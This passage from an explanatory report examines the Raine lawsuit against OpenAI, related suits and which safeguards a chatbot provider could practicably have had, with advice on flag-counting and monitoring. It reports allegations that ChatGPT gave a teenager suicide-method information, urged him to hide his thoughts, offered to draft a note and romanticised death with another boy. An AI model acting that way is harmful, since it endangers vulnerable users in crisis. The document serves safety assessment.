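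In California, whether a jury can use hindsight depends on the claim. The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for the Raine family in autumn 2025, states that a manufacturer must warn of dangers "known or knowable" with the science of the time. Negligence likewise depends on what a reasonable company would have done then. But in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court allowed juries to use hindsight when deciding whether a design was defective. OpenAI could therefore lose on the design claim even if its conduct would have passed the British test.

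If a company adds a safeguard after a death, that shows the safeguard was feasible by then, but it may not have been feasible a year earlier. California courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence, because companies might be afraid to make repairs that could be used against them. The courts do allow this evidence in strict liability claims.

### The Raine case by date

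Adam Raine was 16 when he died on 11 April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to hide his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Guidelines tell ChatGPT to refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | Complaint, quoting OpenAI |
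| Early 2023 | OpenAI starts training models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond supportively | OpenAI |
| 8 May 2024 | A new rulebook, the Model Spec, tells ChatGPT to offer crisis resources and not to "change or quit the conversation" | Complaint, quoting OpenAI |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o, allegedly after cutting months of safety testing to a week | Complaint, citing news reports |
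| September 2024 | Adam starts using ChatGPT regularly, mainly for schoolwork | Complaint |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's software flags two or three of his messages a week for self-harm | Complaint |
| 12 February 2025 | The Model Spec moves self-harm from "disallowed content" to a section on risky situations, but still forbids encouraging or enabling it | Complaint, quoting OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Adam spends an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT | Complaint |
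| April 2025 | The software flags more than 20 messages a week. Adam dies on 11 April | Complaint |
| August 2025 | OpenAI adds break reminders and acknowledges that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency | OpenAI |
| 26 August 2025 | The parents sue. OpenAI states that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Complaint and OpenAI |
| September and October 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls and an updated default model | OpenAI |
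| 25 November 2025 | OpenAI files its answer to the lawsuit | OpenAI |

### What the flags could have shown

According to the complaint, the software flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 of them scoring over 50% and 23 over 90%. A photograph he sent shortly before his death, which the complaint treats as an unmistakable warning, scored 0%. A court would have to establish who at OpenAI, if anyone, could see these scores at the time.

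Adam's use of ChatGPT grew about as fast as his flags did. According to the complaint, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, so the share of his messages that the software flagged may hardly have changed. A provider that monitored only the share could have missed the escalation, so it also needs to count flags for each person.

Counting repeated flags also removes most false alarms. Suppose the software wrongly gives one message in 1,000 a score over 90%, and each user sends 500 messages a month. About 39% of users who are in no danger would get at least one of these scores in a given month, which is far too many to review. If the errors were independent, about 14,400 in every million of these users would get three or more, and only about 170 would get five or more. At five minutes per user, the monthly reviews would take 1,200 hours with a threshold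 of three and 14 hours with a threshold of five. Real errors cluster, because a novelist or a nurse may write about suicide often, so both estimates of review time are too low.

Adam might have reached the higher threshold too late. If these scores rose in line with his other flags, he would have reached five high scores a month only a few weeks before he died. OpenAI could still have built some version of this count from scores it allegedly already had. By August 2025 it also had trained staff reviewing conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, so it knew how to run such a team.

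It is less clear what OpenAI knew about long conversations. In its August statement, OpenAI said it had learned of the weakness "over time" but gave no date. The complaint cites the system card for GPT-5, published that month. GPT-4o had scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in a test of single prompts, but only 73.5% in the new card's tests of longer exchanges. The new prompts may also have been harder, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. But Microsoft had limited the length of Bing chats in February 2023 because long ones went wrong, and Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI over her son's death in October 2024. By early 2025, a provider of a chatbot popular with teenagers had good reason to test long conversations about distress.

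### OpenAI's answer

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's main claims, which are that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he told it he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, he said he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

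His history is a serious argument about causation, which the family has to prove. It is a much weaker argument about precautions, because people with that history most need protection. The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that one safeguard often worked as OpenAI intended, but also that ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger. A provider that has shown someone a helpline dozens of times without apparent effect has reason to try something else.

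OpenAI also blamed "misuse" of ChatGPT. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company pointed out that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. An assessor should give this prohibition little weight as a safeguard, because a suicidal teenager is unlikely to consult the terms of use.

### Which later safeguards were practicable earlier

The table gives a judgement on whether OpenAI could reasonably have had each safeguard by early 2025. These judgements are provisional because the company's costs and internal tests are not public.

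| Safeguard | When it arrived | Reasonably practicable by early 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | August 2025 | Probably. They cost almost nothing, though nobody has shown that they reduce self-harm |
| Tests of longer exchanges | Results published in August 2025 | Yes. The problem was public and such tests are cheap compared with training a model |
| Parental controls and alerts | September 2025 | Yes for the controls. Alerts also needed trained reviewers, and neither helps unless a parent links the account |
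| Routing to a reasoning model | Announced in September 2025 | Doubtful. OpenAI had such models, but a later one handled some kinds of distress worse than the default |
| Default model retrained with clinicians' help | October 2025 | Partly. The work takes months, so the answer depends on when OpenAI should have started |
| Age estimation | January 2026 | Unclear. It was unnecessary for Adam if, as the complaint alleges, ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16 |
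| Trusted contact for adults | Promised "soon" in February 2026 | Probably, but it would not have applied to Adam |
| Warning signs carried between conversations | 2026 | Unclear for the full system. A simple count of flags was practicable |

The speed of some changes suggests that they had already been feasible. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that its October model was more than 95% reliable even in longer, harder conversations, two months after the company acknowledged the weakness. However, OpenAI said on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the work was already under way, so it took longer than two months.

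In the complaint, the safeguard the family most wants is a hard refusal to discuss suicide. They argue that ChatGPT could have done this because it already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. A refusal would have been feasible, but the clinical opinion described earlier mostly favours staying in the conversation, and the instruction not to "quit" is close to that advice. The family also reads the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote covers only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm.

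The family has a better argument about what ChatGPT allegedly wrote as it continued the conversation. OpenAI had decided by early 2023 that its models should not provide self-harm instructions, so it can hardly call that precaution impracticable. If the allegations are accurate, the strongest case against the company under the British test would be that it did not test whether its models gave such instructions in long conversations and did not respond to repeated flags about one child.

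The case also illustrates HSE's rule that relaxing a control requires sound evidence that the risk has fallen. On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" over mental health, had since mitigated the serious issues and could relax the restrictions in most cases. About two weeks later OpenAI published new test results, which measured ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to its users. The results might justify removing a restriction that mainly annoyed people who were well, but they are weak evidence for relaxing one that protected people in crisis.

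### Where the case stands

Fortune (2025) reported seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases, including Raine, in January 2026. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex. The group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Raine does not appear to have reached trial.

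A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability, while the families argue that its design choices are product defects. The National Law Review contrasts two 2023 rulings on social media. A California court found Facebook more like a service, but a federal court considered each platform function separately. Even if OpenAI wins this point, the negligence claims could continue.

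### How later claims change what a provider should know

Any provider can learn about a hazard or a failed safeguard from a credible claim in a lawsuit, even if nobody has sued that provider. But the growing number of lawsuits doesn't show how often harm occurs.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it. The states also allege that some guardrails are easy to get round and that insiders had warned of the dangers. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

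The states share lawyers and the complaints contain large identical passages, so these are not eight independent findings. The allegation about guardrails is the most useful for a safety review because OpenAI and its competitors can test it themselves.

One of the private suits filed the same day has new information about self-harm. It concerns Mathias Habib, who lived in Lebanon and died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, describes him as a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. Focal News reports the allegation that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, romanticised death and did not end the conversation when he asked whether he should kill himself. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The Hill and Works suits, filed with it, mainly concern psychosis.

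Unlike in Raine, the alleged crisis in the Habib case came months after OpenAI's changes of autumn 2025, and after it had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If the allegations are true, the newer safeguards had a serious gap. Also unlike in Raine, the chatbot allegedly raised the dangerous themes before the boy had shown any sign of distress, which is a further reason for a classifier to check the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages.

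Another suit, against Google, moved to a federal court in California in November 2026. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* summarises a North Carolina couple's claim that Gemini, on school-issued Chromebooks, led their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her suicide plan. These too are only allegations, but they are enough reason for any provider that supplies schools to reopen its assessment, because a safeguard that relies on parents may not work on a device that the school controls. The provider should establish who receives an alert at night or during the holidays.

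The National Law Review concludes from the coordination of the cases that "We couldn’t have known" can no longer succeed as an argument. That is a fair warning about future conduct, but it goes too far for past conduct, because the suits of 2026 can't show what OpenAI should have known when Adam died in April 2025. They do make ignorance much harder to plead for a death in 2027. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. A provider can accept that and still investigate the alleged fault, since a test takes few resources and doesn't require the provider to admit anything.

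### What a provider should monitor

A provider first needs a record of incidents, including near misses in which the chatbot failed but nobody was harmed. Each entry should include the model version, the system prompt, the replies, any flags and what the provider did next. The provider can't rely on its own systems to find every case. The Raines learned of ChatGPT's alleged role by searching their son's devices, and the Habib family went three months without information while the Lebanese police examined Mathias's devices. A named contact for bereaved families and coroners would cost very little.

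The second part of monitoring is for clinicians to regularly review a sample of conversations, both flagged and unflagged. The sample has to be large enough to show a change. Suppose that 30 of 2,000 conversations containing a disclosure got no offer of help before a model update, and 50 of 2,000 got none after it. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40, so the provider should investigate. With samples of 200, the same rates would give 3 failures and 5, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The provider should tell users about the review, remove names from the conversations and limit who has access to them.

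Thirdly, the provider should repeat its tests after each change to the model, prompt, persona or memory. It should keep some test conversations the same so that results are comparable, and take others from recent incidents. OpenAI did this when it compared its August and October 2025 default models. The provider should also decide before testing what result would delay the release, because it will be under pressure to explain away a bad score once the launch date is close.

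Finally, people outside the company need access to data. Approved researchers could study conversations in a secure system without taking copies away. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets British ministers write rules on researchers' access to information held by services regulated under the Online Safety Act, but those rules would not cover a chatbot outside the Online Safety Act. Its provider could offer access voluntarily, and a coroner investigating a death would have particular reason to ask for it.

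### What providers now publish

The largest companies publish much more than they did when Adam Raine died. OpenAI has released estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, test results for successive models, and a report on teenagers. Anthropic's system cards include results for whole conversations about self-harm.

Some of the figures are hard to use. OpenAI reports that carrying safety context between conversations improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%. If the model had started at 50%, that could mean a rise to 69.5% if the 39% is a relative increase, or to 89% if it means percentage points. An assessor needs the scores before and after the change, and the number of conversations tested.

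No large provider appears to publish a regular count of self-harm incidents, the failure rate in a random sample of real conversations, or a list of the safeguards it considered and rejected. A provider could release all three without revealing anyone's messages.
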